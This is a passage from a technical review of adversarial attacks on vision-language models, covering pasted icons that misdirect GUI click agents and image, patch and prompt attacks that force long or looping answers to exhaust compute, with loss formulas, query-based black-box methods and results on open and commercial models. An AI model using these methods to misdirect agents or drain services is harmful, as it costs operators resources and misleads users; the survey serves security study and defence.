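| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 8% | 31.70% | 32.87% |

The top row is weak evidence about the attack because Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only about 11% of the tasks even without an added element. The 885 tasks should have been easy, and Wang and colleagues list a score of 88.8% for the model on ScreenSpot-v2, so the low figure suggests a fault in how the test prompted the model or read its coordinates.

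For the other four models, the search clearly did better than random placement, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the random column counts 15 added elements in total, while five rounds of the search allow up to 45. When Yang and colleagues compared the methods by the number of elements added, the search was still well ahead.

These rates depend on repeated attempts and on feedback from earlier ones. A single suggestion fooled UI-TARS in 6% of cases and GUI-Owl in 11%. Removing the record of earlier attempts lowered the final rate on GUI-Owl from 51% to 45%. An attacker who gets only one chance with a live agent should expect a much lower rate than the table shows, unless they can rehearse on a similar model.

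The elements transferred between models far better than MissClick's pixel changes did. The attack worked almost equally well on each model whichever of the two the search had used. The paper reports a difference of "less than one" point, but the gap in the table reaches two. However, the transferred elements mainly made a model miss its target. After the first success on a screenshot, the researchers continued the search and recorded where the later clicks landed. UI-TARS clicked an added element in 22.73% of these attempts when the search had targeted UI-TARS itself, but in only 2.77% when it had targeted GUI-Owl. With random elements, the share was below 1%. Choosing what the agent clicks therefore still seems to require at least query access to that agent.

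Yang and colleagues later extended the test to ten more models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from February 2026, missed the correct element in about 22% of cases, compared with 3% for random elements. Among general-purpose models of the Qwen3-VL family, the rate fell from about 38% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Among models specialised in GUI tasks, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. For example, OpenCUA-32B was easier to fool than OpenCUA-7B.

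As with MissClick, the experiment gives the attacker a good deal of freedom. The attacker has the instruction and the location of the correct element, and can paste an icon almost anywhere on the screen, even into a desktop toolbar that no web page could alter.

### Misclicks without an attacker

GUI grounding models also make many mistakes on clean screenshots. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested three related 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from saved web pages. They compared direct instructions, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", with spatial ones, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". They checked by hand that each instruction matched only one element.

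| Model | Direct instruction | Spatial instruction | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 |

UI-TARS lost more accuracy when instructions were reworded than when Yang and colleagues added icons to screenshots over five rounds. The two tests use different screenshots, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a high score on direct instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on other requests.

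Changes to the pages themselves had smaller effects. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, while new styles and smaller text made little difference on average. Restyling the page still changed many individual results, turning 378 correct clicks into wrong ones and 320 wrong clicks into correct ones.

These counts give a baseline for the attacks. Across the three models and both kinds of instruction, about 3,250 of 4,680 clicks were correct on the original pages. Zooming out made 485 of these (15%) wrong, and restyling made 12% wrong. Under Ran and Zhao's definition, each of these errors would count as a successful untargeted attack. MissClick's rates of 73 to 75% are far above this baseline. A rate of 10 or 20% would be much weaker evidence that an attack did more than zooming out or restyling does.

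The spatial errors are also hard to remove with light training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS on up to 25,000 altered or ordinary screenshots, adjusting 0.042% of its parameters. Its average accuracy on the original pages stayed the same or fell by up to two points. They did not test heavier training. GTA1, which starts from UI-TARS and adds reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks, did much better on spatial instructions. Prompting the models to reason in words before answering helped UI-TARS and Qwen2.5-VL with these instructions but made GTA1 worse.

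## Repetition loops and direct control of answer length (2025–2026)

The attacks of 2024 lower the probability of the EOS token, which usually makes the answer longer. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* that this gives the attacker little control over its length. At each step, PGD computes how the pixels affect the probability of EOS at every position of the current answer. But if the new pixels change the fifth word, for example, the model writes a different text from there on, and the gradient for the later positions was computed for words that are no longer in the answer.

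In their own rerun of verbose images, on 100 MS-COCO photographs with an output limit of 1,024 tokens, the attack pushed 70% of answers past 1,000 tokens on Qwen2-VL-2B, but only 42% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. If those long LLaVA answers all ran to the limit, the rest averaged about 150 tokens, not far above the 108 for clean images. So for any one image, the attack tended either to push the answer close to the limit or to lengthen it very little.

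Some of this weakness may come from stopping the optimisation early. When Luo and colleagues ran PGD for 5,000 steps, verbose images made InstructBLIP produce 1,004 tokens on average. Fu and colleagues used 300 steps with the same limit and got 332. The two tests also used different photographs and questions, so the number of steps is only part of the explanation.

### Punctuation and small hidden states

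LingoLoop, which Fu and colleagues published in June 2025, is based on the observation that answers end at predictable places. The researchers gave each of four models 10,000 photographs, labelled every word of the answers with its part of speech, and recorded the probability of EOS at the next position. In all four models, EOS was much more likely after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs, as expected, since a description normally stops at the end of a sentence.

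LingoLoop uses these averages to weight the EOS loss:

L_EOS = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ^EOS(x′), with wᵢ ≈ 10⁵ · P̄(tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the length of the answer, fᵢ^EOS is the probability of EOS at position i, tᵢ₋₁ is the part of speech of the preceding word, and P̄ is the average probability of EOS after that part of speech. If P̄ were 0.01 after a full stop and 0.00001 after an adjective, the weights would be 1,000 and 1. (The abstract speaks of adjusting "attention weights", but the weights apply to this loss and leave the model's attention mechanism alone.)

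On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, weighting the EOS loss by part of speech raised the output to 927 tokens, from 844 with the unweighted loss. The gain may be modest partly because the unweighted loss already favours likely stopping points. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so a position where EOS has a probability of 0.00001 contributes almost nothing to the gradient, with or without the weights. Weights measured on three other models worked nearly as well, producing 901 to 921 tokens.

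A second loss is meant to trap the model in repetition. It penalises the size of the hidden states:

L_rep = (λ/N) Σₖ r̄ₖ, with r̄ₖ = (1/L) Σₗ ‖hₖ⁽ˡ⁾‖₂

The vector hₖ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of output token k in layer l, L is the number of layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fu and colleagues chose this target after mixing ordinary and loop-causing images in batches of 20. The hidden states were smaller and more uniform in batches with more loop-causing images.

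This is a correlation, and small vectors need not be similar. For example, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) point in different directions. Still, the loss alone raised the output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 68 tokens to 562, and adding it to the weighted EOS loss raised it from 927 to 964. Momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, then brought every answer to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Too strong a penalty shortened the answers again.

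Verbose images push the hidden states in roughly the opposite direction, because their diversity loss rewards large and varied vectors. Both approaches produced long answers, which suggests that an attack can prolong a model's output in at least two ways, by making the text rambling or by making it repetitive.

The main test used 200 MS-COCO images, a perturbation budget of 8, greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 tokens:

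| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, verbose images | Tokens, LingoLoop | Energy, clean → LingoLoop (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 332 | 1,002 | 429 → 3,152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 395 | 1,020 | 430 → 7,091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 346 | 798 | 445 → 3,840 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 362 | 554 | 379 → 2,772 |

Only the first two models gave near-maximal answers, although Fu and colleagues describe all four that way. InternVL3-8B's answers averaged 54% of the limit. The attack was robust on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which produced 991 tokens at half the budget and about 1,010 when it sampled its words at random.

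### A target text that repeats

An attacker can also choose the repetition in advance. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RECITE. (The first author is Haoran Gao, not Kuofeng Gao, who worked on verbose images.) RECITE cuts the model's normal answer at the first punctuation mark and builds a target from the fragment before it. In the word version, the fragment's last word appears five more times, as in "a field of flowers flowers flowers flowers flowers flowers". In the sentence version, the whole fragment appears five times in a row.

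The attack then adjusts the pixels to make this target as likely as possible:

min_δ −Σᵢ log p( Rᵢ | R₍<ᵢ₎, x + δ, question )

R is the target text and Rᵢ is its i-th token. Targeted attacks on grounding use the same kind of sum, with the attacker's box in place of the repeating text.

The target covers only the beginning of the answer, and RECITE relies on the model to continue the pattern. To test this reliance, the researchers left the images unchanged and appended repeating text to the written question. With ten repetitions of a word, between 50% and 100% of the requests ended in endless generation, depending on the model. The probability of the repeated word also rises as the loop goes on, and its lead over the next most likely token grows. The attacker therefore needs to control only a few dozen tokens at most, which largely avoids the problem of predicting a long answer.

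The tests covered seven models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP families. For each model, the researchers altered 50 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale if the pixel range printed in the paper is right. An attack counted as successful if the answer reached 500 tokens. The word version succeeded on 78% to 100% of the images, depending on the model, and the sentence version on 16% to 72%. Computing an altered image took 15 to 61 seconds, whereas searching for a text prompt with a similar effect took half an hour to almost two hours.

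With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the word version produced answers averaging 2,021 to 2,048 tokens, compared with 34 to 197 for clean images. These averages can't include the failed attempts. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, where 78% of attempts succeeded, the average over all 50 images could be no higher than about 1,710 even if every success ran to the limit, but the reported average is 2,021. The paper's headline increase of 26 times therefore applies only to the images on which the attack worked.

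The abstract uses the figure of 26 for response time, but the body uses it for answer length and reports that response time rises "over 54×". That larger factor comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose response time rose from 1.75 to 96 seconds. The factor was 31 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 6 for InstructBLIP-7B, which already took 191 seconds to produce clean answers on the same hardware.

### Searching for a prompt, then hiding it in an image

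Luo and colleagues' own attack, Verbose-Text Induction, optimizes answer length directly through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score and no gradient. In the first stage, a small language model, GPT-2 XL, writes candidate prompts. The researchers repeat the first few tokens of each candidate until they fill all the positions normally occupied by visual tokens. InstructBLIP, for example, uses 32 visual tokens per image, so a two-token fragment appears 16 times. The target model then answers this input, and the researchers train GPT-2 XL using the number of tokens in the answer as the reward.

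The second stage turns the winning fragment into an image. Write vᵢ for the i-th visual token of the altered image and tᵢ for the embedding of the text token that filled the same place in the first stage. The attack minimises

L = −mean( cos(vᵢ, tᵢ) ) + α · std( cos(vᵢ, tᵢ) ).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The first term brings the visual tokens closer to the text. The standard deviation, weighted by α = 0.8, keeps a few well-matched tokens from offsetting many poor matches.

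The finished attack changes only the image. The target never receives GPT-2 XL's prompt as text, and the user's request stays "Please describe this picture." The attack optimizes length explicitly only in the first stage. It then adjusts the pixels to raise a similarity score, in the hope that an image resembling the fragment will have the same effect.

All four models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the perturbation budget was 8:

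| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, verbose images | Tokens, Verbose-Text Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 158 | 809 | 1,024 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 108 | 519 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 12 | 1,004 | 1,014 |
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 933 | 1,024 |

On three of the models, every answer ran to the limit, which is good evidence of control over answer length, at least for images that an attacker computes one at a time. The advantage over verbose images is large on the two newer models and very small on InstructBLIP. Smaller budgets weakened the attack considerably. The average fell to 793 tokens at a budget of 4 and 380 at 2, in a test apparently run on InstructBLIP.

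Luo and colleagues call their setting "gray-box" because the second stage needs the weights of the vision encoder and the connector but not those of the language model. The first stage, however, requires the attacker to insert text embeddings where the image should be, which no ordinary image-upload service allows. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the whole model, which is more access than "gray-box" suggests.

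### One patch for every video

An attacker has no time to run hundreds of PGD steps on each clip of a live video stream. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a single patch in advance and paste it into the same corner of every frame. They argue that a concentrated patch also survives better than faint changes spread over the frames, because video models skip many frames and average the features of the rest.

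They train the patch on a set of public videos with full access to the target's weights. As in RECITE, the main loss makes a repetitive target text likely, with extra weight on its first K tokens. Another term lowers the probability that the answer opens with "Yes", "No" or EOS, since the intended victims answer closed questions such as whether a driver should take over the wheel. (The formula for training the shared patch leaves this term out, although the one for a single video includes it.) The last term penalises EOS throughout the opening:

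L_stop = −(1/K) Σₖ log( 1 − pₖ(EOS) )

This penalty is about 0.01 when EOS has a probability of 0.01 and 3 when it has a probability of 0.95, so it mainly affects positions where the model is about to stop.

With answers limited to 512 tokens, the patch lengthened LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's average answer to driving videos from 28 to 334 tokens and increased its response time from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. Verbose images, adapted to video, produced 31 tokens, and the captioning attack of 2022 produced 33. The comparison favours the patch because its pixels can take any colour. The comparison also leaves out the 2024 attack designed for video, which used much fainter changes. Tang and colleagues call their trigger inconspicuous, but a person can see a patch that replaces part of the picture.

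The ratios Tang and colleagues report are much larger than the growth in average length. Their table gives this result a ratio of 67, although 334 tokens is only 12 times 28. Random noise has a ratio of 5.15 in the same table, although the average length rose only from 28 to 31 tokens. They probably computed a ratio for each video and then averaged the ratios, so a clip whose answer grows from one word to a sentence can raise the average a great deal, even if the other answers stay the same length.

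### Changing the question, or writing on the scene

An attacker who is also the user can change the question as well as the image. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that changes both. It starts with a short request and adds phrases about visible attributes, spatial relations and the scene as a whole. After each change of wording, PGD updates the image within a budget of 8. A second stage adds more phrases that bring in new words. The attack then keeps the pair of image and request that used the most energy when the researchers ran it.

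On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, response time rose by a factor of 4.6 and estimated energy use by a factor of 5.3. On BLIP-2, the factors were 36.6 and 32.7. Ni and colleagues report that neither the optimised prompt nor the optimised image explains the effect on its own, and that prompt length doesn't explain it either. Their controls used neutral prompts, optimised only the prompt, or optimised only the image. These controls matter because asking for more detail can itself make a model write more, as the verbose images paper showed with MiniGPT-4.

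A joint attack is also a narrower threat than an altered image alone. An attacker can post an altered photograph and wait for someone else to ask about it, but has to submit a joint attack personally. If the service charges by the token, the attacker pays for the long answer, so Ni and colleagues see the main risk in free, flat-rate and internal services.

Text in a scene can also make a model do extra work. According to Xing and colleagues, an attack called Overthink-Triggered Slowdown uses such text to make the VLMs that control robots reason excessively. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take as much computation to generate as any others. Gu and colleagues mention a harmless-looking text prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens in a language model. In a scene, the trigger would be words in the robot's camera view,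 such as those on a sign. People can read them too, so the words would have to seem harmless to avoid suspicion.

### How repetitive the answers are

The methods differ most in what keeps the answer going, and this also determines how easily an operator could recognise it:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the optimisation pursues | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoLoop | the pixels | low EOS probability and small hidden states | yes |
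| RECITE | the pixels | a target text that repeats | yes |
| Verbose-Text Induction | the pixels | similarity to a prompt that caused long answers | not measured |
| VidDoS | a corner of each frame | a repetitive target and a late EOS | intended |
| Joint pixel-prompt attack | the pixels and the request | energy use | rarely loops |

Xing and colleagues use a common measure of repetition, one minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to all n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. An answer made up of the same token 100 times contains 97 four-token runs, all identical, and scores 1 − 1/97 ≈ 0.99.

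Some of LingoLoop's loops are more complex. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes a numbered list in which almost every entry is a slice of bread with a bite taken out. In another, InstructBLIP lists about 35 objects, from purses and pencils to wheelchairs, and then starts again. Longer cycles repeat each phrase fewer times before the output reaches its limit, which helps explain why a repetition filter caught only 36% to 68% of LingoLoop's outputs, depending on its setting.

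Someone who sees the repetition may still not suspect the image. Fu and colleagues gave 50 looping answers to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them that something was wrong and asked for the most likely cause. Both models attributed all 50 cases to an internal glitch, whether or not they were shown the altered image. Haoran Gao's group reports that RECITE evaded two automated filters, but both examined the text of the request, which RECITE does not change, so the result does not show whether a filter on the answers would work.

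Ni and colleagues say that their attack rarely causes loops. If so, operators could not detect it by counting repeated phrases, only by the length and cost of the answer. They also describe an earlier attack, Hidden Tail, which can extend an answer with special tokens that the user's screen does not show. The user may then see an ordinary answer while the operator pays for a much longer one.

### Using one perturbation again

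VidDoS has the strongest design for reuse because Tang and colleagues train a universal patch on one set of videos and apply it to others without further computation. They assume access to the target model's weights, so the patch may not work on other models.

RECITE can also produce a single perturbation for a batch of images by optimising the loss averaged over the batch. Haoran Gao and colleagues show it working on several images of the same category, but those images were part of the optimisation, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new images.

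LingoLoop computes a new perturbation for every image. Fu and colleagues tested whether the altered images still work when the user asks something else. Images made for the question "What is shown in this image?" had driven Qwen2.5-VL-3B to a limit of 2,048 tokens. With four rewordings of the request, the averages fell to between 550 and 611 tokens, still 4 to 8 times the clean length. Requests in Chinese, French and Japanese gave 579 to 682 tokens. Most of the attack's effect thus depends on the exact wording, though a posted image would still lengthen answers for users who word their request differently.

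The altered images lengthened answers even to questions unrelated to the picture. When asked which planet is closest to the Sun, the model normally used about 10 tokens, but it used 129 with the altered images. In the published example, it correctly answered Mercury, wrote a paragraph about the planet and ended with a string of repeated hashtags.

The effect on another model was much weaker. Images computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the output of the 32-billion-parameter version from 195 tokens to 357, and images computed on InternVL3-8B raised it from 191 to 288. Random noise alone had raised the output from 195 tokens to 231, so a fair part of the increase is unrelated to loops.

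### Factors that cannot be compared

As with verbose images, the reported increases in answer length depend on the clean answers and the output limit, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The clearest case is InstructBLIP, which wrote 1,002 tokens under LingoLoop and 1,014 under Verbose-Text Induction, both with a limit of 1,024, yet the reported increases are 11.6-fold and 87-fold. The difference comes almost entirely from the clean answers, which averaged 86 tokens in the LingoLoop test and 12 in the other because the researchers asked different questions.

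The output limit has just as large an effect. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B with MS-COCO images, LingoLoop filled every limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens, so its answers went from 3.8 to 30 times the clean length with no change in the method. When Fu and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 for the images made at 2,048, the answers averaged 23,845 tokens, or 352 times the clean length. The "367×" in the abstract is the corresponding figure for ImageNet.

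VidDoS's reported 205× increase in answer length was possible under a limit of only 512 tokens because the clean answers were so short. If the figure is a ratio of averages, they averaged at most 2.5 tokens. The attack therefore added at most about 510 tokens per request, while LingoLoop's 15× increase on Qwen2.5-VL-3B added more than 950.

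## Slowdown attacks without access to the model's internals (2025–2026)

Most of the slowdown attacks described so far use the model's weights to compute changes to the image. Companies that sell access to a VLM usually keep the weights secret, so an attacker sees only what the service returns, which is the finished answer and sometimes a score for each token. Researchers have lengthened answers both with and without these scores, but each altered image can take hundreds or thousands of queries.

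### Estimating a gradient from queries

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, describe their work as the first test of how well a VLM's efficiency withstands a black-box attack. The attacker poses as an ordinary user, submits an image, and receives the answer's text and the model's token scores.

The attack tries to raise a weighted sum of three quantities:

L_len = N

L_eos = −Σᵢ ω^(N−i) pᵢ(EOS)

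L_var = −(1/N) Σᵢ D_KL(p̃ᵢ, U)

N is the length of the answer, which VLMInferSlow can use directly because it never computes a true gradient. The second quantity penalises the probability of EOS. Since ω is less than 1, the penalty is largest at the last position, where the model stopped, and shrinks quickly towards the start of the answer. The third quantity rewards uncertainty about the next token, like the uncertainty loss of 2024, but p̃ᵢ covers only the 100 most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

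To find out which way to change the pixels, the attack adds a random noise pattern μ to the current image and queries the model. It then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If the first image scores higher, the pattern points in a useful direction. With q patterns, the estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ μⱼ · [ L(δ + ημⱼ) − L(δ − ημⱼ) ] / 2η,

where δ is the perturbation so far, η is the strength of the noise and L is the weighted sum. Suppose adding a pattern gives a score of 14 and subtracting it gives 10. The pattern then enters the estimate with a weight of 4/2η. If the scores were the other way round, the weight would be negative. The attack moves the image along ĝ and scales the change back if its total size exceeds the budget.

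Each gradient estimate is crude, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and a handful of random patterns can capture only a tiny part of the true gradient. The attack compensates by taking many steps. The published settings amount to about 5,000 queries per image, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a service with a request quota would be hard to attack this way.

The length term is also weak because a small change to the image often leaves the output text unchanged. Both queries then return the same N, and the pattern provides no information for this term. The token probabilities still change slightly each time, so the other two terms can show a direction.

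### Doubling a short caption

The main test used four small captioning models: BLIP, GIT, Florence-2 and a version of Flamingo with a 125-million-parameter language model. Each described 1,000 images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet. The last column gives the result for verbose images computed with full access to the weights.

| Model | Images | Length | Response time | Energy | Length, verbose images |
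|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | MS-COCO | +128.47% | +105.56% | +115.19% | +122.39% |
| | ImageNet | +103.44% | +78.42% | +70.32% | +137.92% |
| BLIP | MS-COCO | +71.95% | +54.98% | +65.41% | +125.10% |
| | ImageNet | +74.38% | +66.89% | +55.58% | +134.35% |
| GIT | MS-COCO | +75.93% | +66.67% | +78.59% | +100.31% |
| | ImageNet | +93.86% | +115.38% | +84.82% | +119.21% |
| Florence-2 | MS-COCO | +51.96% | +42.42% | +51.50% | +20.31% |
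| | ImageNet | +47.39% | +42.86% | +65.83% | +23.86% |

The abstract gives 128.47% as the largest increase in "computational cost", but this is the increase in length. The largest increases in response time and energy are both about 115%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack performs comparably to white-box methods. But they ran the white-box attacks for only 50 steps, while the original paper used 1,000 and made BLIP's captions about 30 times as long. The comparison shows only that an attack using thousands of queries can rival a white-box attack stopped early, so access to the weights may still be valuable.

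The increases are also small in absolute terms. In the published examples, a Flamingo caption grows from 6 tokens to 39 and a Florence-2 description from 68 to 182. Both increases are well above the average. Doubling a ten-token caption adds ten passes through a small model.

Some of these models produce longer answers when the image is disturbed in any way. Random noise lengthened GIT's answers on ImageNet by 43%, and JPEG compression lengthened BLIP's by 36%. These results show that answer length is unstable even without an attack, but they don't fairly measure how much of the attack's effect comes from noise, because both changed the pixels far more than the attack did.

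Verbose images computed on the other three models changed answer length by −7% to +18%. These results suggest that transfer to an unrelated model is much weaker than the transfer reported in 2024, which was mostly between models that shared an image encoder.

VLMInferSlow also lengthened the output of larger models, by 79% to 82% on LLaVA-1.5, 61% to 68% on Qwen2.5-VL and 47% to 56% on MiniGPT-4. The decoding rule made little difference on Flamingo, where the increase stayed between 113% and 130% under greedy decoding, beam search and two kinds of random sampling.

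### Token scores that services withhold

Wang and colleagues assume that the service returns logits, as they write that most mainstream commercial providers do, including OpenAI and Google. That claim is doubtful for current services, and Xing and colleagues' main objection to the attack is that it needs these token scores. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Anthropic lists the log-probability setting as ignored in its interface for users of OpenAI's software.

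Services that do return scores usually return only a few. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety failures in text models, treats scores for the 20 most probable tokens as typical. VLMInferSlow uses the top 100 and the probability of EOS at every position, but EOS will rarely be among the top 20 in the middle of a sentence.

But withholding the token scores might weaken this attack without stopping it, at least on Flamingo, a small model. An attacker who sees only the finished answer can still count its words. When Wang and colleagues used only the length term, answers to MS-COCO images grew by 64%, half the full effect. With only the two terms that need token scores, answers grew by 35%.

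*Hidden Tail* (2025), which describes another slowdown attack, objects that the verbose images and VLMInferSlow attacks both prepare an image for one fixed prompt, which limits their use for images posted online. This limitation matters less when attackers send the request themselves, as in VLMInferSlow's threat model.

### A patch found from answer length alone

Xing and colleagues designed ChronoPatch, an attack that needs only the model's finished answer. It changes one part of the image, covering at most 5% of the area in the main tests, and works in two stages.

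The first stage searches for a patch that lengthens the answer. It starts with many random patches in different places, keeps those that produce the longest answers regardless of how they look, and combines and varies them. The genetic algorithm that found sponge examples in 2020 used the same principle, but selected for energy or time instead of answer length.

The second stage makes the patch fainter while keeping the answer long. It tries to solve

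min_Δ ‖M ⊙ Δ‖₂, subject to N(x + M ⊙ Δ) ≥ τ.

Here x is the original picture, Δ is the change to it, and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so M ⊙ Δ changes only the patch. N is the length of the answer, and τ is a threshold somewhat above the normal length. For each query, this stage uses only whether the answer is still long enough.

Existing methods for this kind of problem assume that the attacker can change the whole image, but Xing and colleagues adapted one to work within a small region. After 1,000 queries, their version had reduced the L2 norm of the change to 10.4 on Qwen3-VL and 4.1 on InternVL3, compared with 25.1 and 22.2 for the standard method.

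### Results beside a rerun of verbose images

Xing and colleagues tested four open models with greedy decoding and an output limit of 1,024 tokens, or 512 for BLIP. They also reran verbose images and VLMInferSlow on the same pictures. These are the results on MS-COCO, with clean lengths calculated from the published increases:

| Model (clean length) | Attack | Tokens | Length | Response time | Energy |
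|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large (23) | Verbose images | 23 | +4% | +5% | +6% |
| | VLMInferSlow | 26 | +14% | +11% | +11% |
| | ChronoPatch | 30 | +48% | +48% | +41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (128) | Verbose images | 202 | +58% | +54% | +49% |
| | VLMInferSlow | 159 | +25% | +25% | +25% |
| | ChronoPatch | 185 | +45% | +47% | +44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (403) | Verbose images | 727 | +84% | +84% | +60% |
| | VLMInferSlow | 488 | +21% | +19% | +24% |
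| | ChronoPatch | 938 | +133% | +142% | +130% |
| InternVL3-8B (244) | Verbose images | 389 | +60% | +68% | +58% |
| | VLMInferSlow | 321 | +32% | +28% | +34% |
| | ChronoPatch | 1,022 | +320% | +293% | +250% |

The 48% increase in length for BLIP does not match its averages, which rise by about a third, from 23 to 30 tokens. On ImageNet, ChronoPatch raised response time by 41% to 280% and energy by 34% to 238%.

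ChronoPatch did better than verbose images in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, even though verbose images had access to the weights. But the rerun allowed every attack to change only 5% of the picture. Verbose images originally spread faint changes over all the pixels, and an attacker who knows the weights has no reason to accept that limit. The paper reports that it matched the area, but not how strongly verbose images could change the colours inside it. The rerun is therefore better evidence about small patches than about the relative strength of white-box and black-box attacks. It also leaves out LingoLoop and RECITE, the stronger white-box attacks of 2025.

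The effect of ChronoPatch varies widely between models. It added about 7 tokens to a BLIP caption and nearly 780 to an InternVL3 answer. Resistance to one slowdown attack is also a poor guide to resistance to another. InternVL3-8B was the hardest of four models for LingoLoop to slow down, reaching only 554 tokens under the same limit. These results don't show that ChronoPatch is the stronger method, because the prompts differed and LingoLoop used faint changes, whereas ChronoPatch begins with patches of any colour.

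On the two newest models, much of the added text was repetition. The share of repeated four-token runs rose from 0.4% to 29.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 8.1% to 65.8% on InternVL3, but stayed below 3% on BLIP and LLaVA. ChronoPatch's search selects only for answer length, and on the two newest models the longest answers were often loops.

Greedy decoding without a control on repetition makes such loops more likely. In Xing and colleagues' defence tests, a penalty on repeated tokens shortened the attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. Many operators could switch on such a penalty. The figures for the open models therefore come from an unusually vulnerable configuration.

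### How much the search contributes

An attack that tries hundreds of images and keeps the one with the longest answer will gain something from luck alone. The controls in the main test apply noise or JPEG compression only once, so they cannot measure this gain, but Xing and colleagues also tested random search. On Qwen3-VL, it raised the average answer length from 403 tokens on clean images to 730, about 60% of the increase ChronoPatch achieved, and 63% of the images reached the output limit. A plain genetic algorithm did only slightly better, with 739 tokens. Under these settings, Qwen3-VL seems easy to push into long answers, even without a sophisticated method.

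Larger models take more queries. Xing and colleagues ran the attack on four sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| Parameters | Increase in length | Average queries to reach the output limit | Share reaching it within 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +183% | 312 | 92% |
| 4 billion | +172% | 461 | 82% |
| 8 billion | +133% | 794 | 69% |
| 32 billion | +110% | 1,093 | 36% |

The number of queries is better evidence of resistance than the increase in length. All four models presumably had the same output limit, so longer normal answers leave less room for an increase. For the 32-billion-parameter model, an increase of 110% would reach a limit of 1,024 tokens from a normal length of 487.

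The query counts also look too low for a typical image. The paper states that capping the first stage at 30,000 queries preserves 93% of the gain on Qwen3-VL-8B, so some images must need far more than the average of 794. On LLaVA and BLIP, caps of 20,000 and 40,000 queries preserved 92% and 91% of the gain, respectively. The averages probably include only the images that reached the limit. Making the patch faint after the first stage takes thousands more queries.

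In a white-box attack, the attacker prepares the image on their own hardware, but here the operator's hardware does that work, generating an answer to every query in the search. On Qwen3-VL-8B, 794 answers of normal length would total about 320,000 tokens, while the finished image adds about 535 tokens per use, so it would have to be used roughly 600 times to add as many tokens as the search. On a free service, the search itself is the larger burden on the operator, and hundreds of near-identical pictures from one account should be fairly easy to notice. If the service charges by the token, the attacker pays for all of these tokens.

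### Visible patches and conflicting figures

Xing and colleagues concede that people may notice the patch. The standard measure of perceptual difference averaged only 0.011 to 0.019 after 1,000 second-stage queries, but it covers the whole picture, at least 95% of which is unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the longest answers and the faintest patches belong to the same images. The paper gives the average of 938 tokens on Qwen3-VL both as the main result and in a test of the first stage, before the patch becomes fainter. For that test, it also reports that 95.8% of the images reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which would put the average at 981 or higher. The 938 may have been measured after the second stage, but the paper does not specify this.

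A second conflict concerns the size of the patch. The increase for Qwen3-VL on MS-COCO is 132.53% in the main results but 110.68% in the table on repetition and the defence tests. The comparison of patch sizes lists 110.68% for a patch covering 3% of the picture. The defence tests pair this figure with a 142.42% increase in response time, which is the main result for a 5% patch, so they seem to mix two experiments. Either increase would be substantial, but the uncertainty matters more for the defences, because their apparent benefit depends on which figure is the baseline.

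Larger patches did not always lengthen answers more. A patch covering 1% of the picture lengthened answers by 69%, and one covering 10% lengthened them by 88%, less than the 3% patch did. A larger patch gives the search more pixels to work with but also far more combinations to try.

### Three commercial services

Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial models through their public interfaces, with at most 500 queries for each:

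| Model | Length | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +81.5% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +42.4% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +37.6% | 2.29 times |

These increases are much smaller than on Qwen3-VL or InternVL3, but they would still matter to an operator who saw them on many requests. The lengths are token counts reported by the providers. The researchers could measure response time only from the user's side and could not measure energy.

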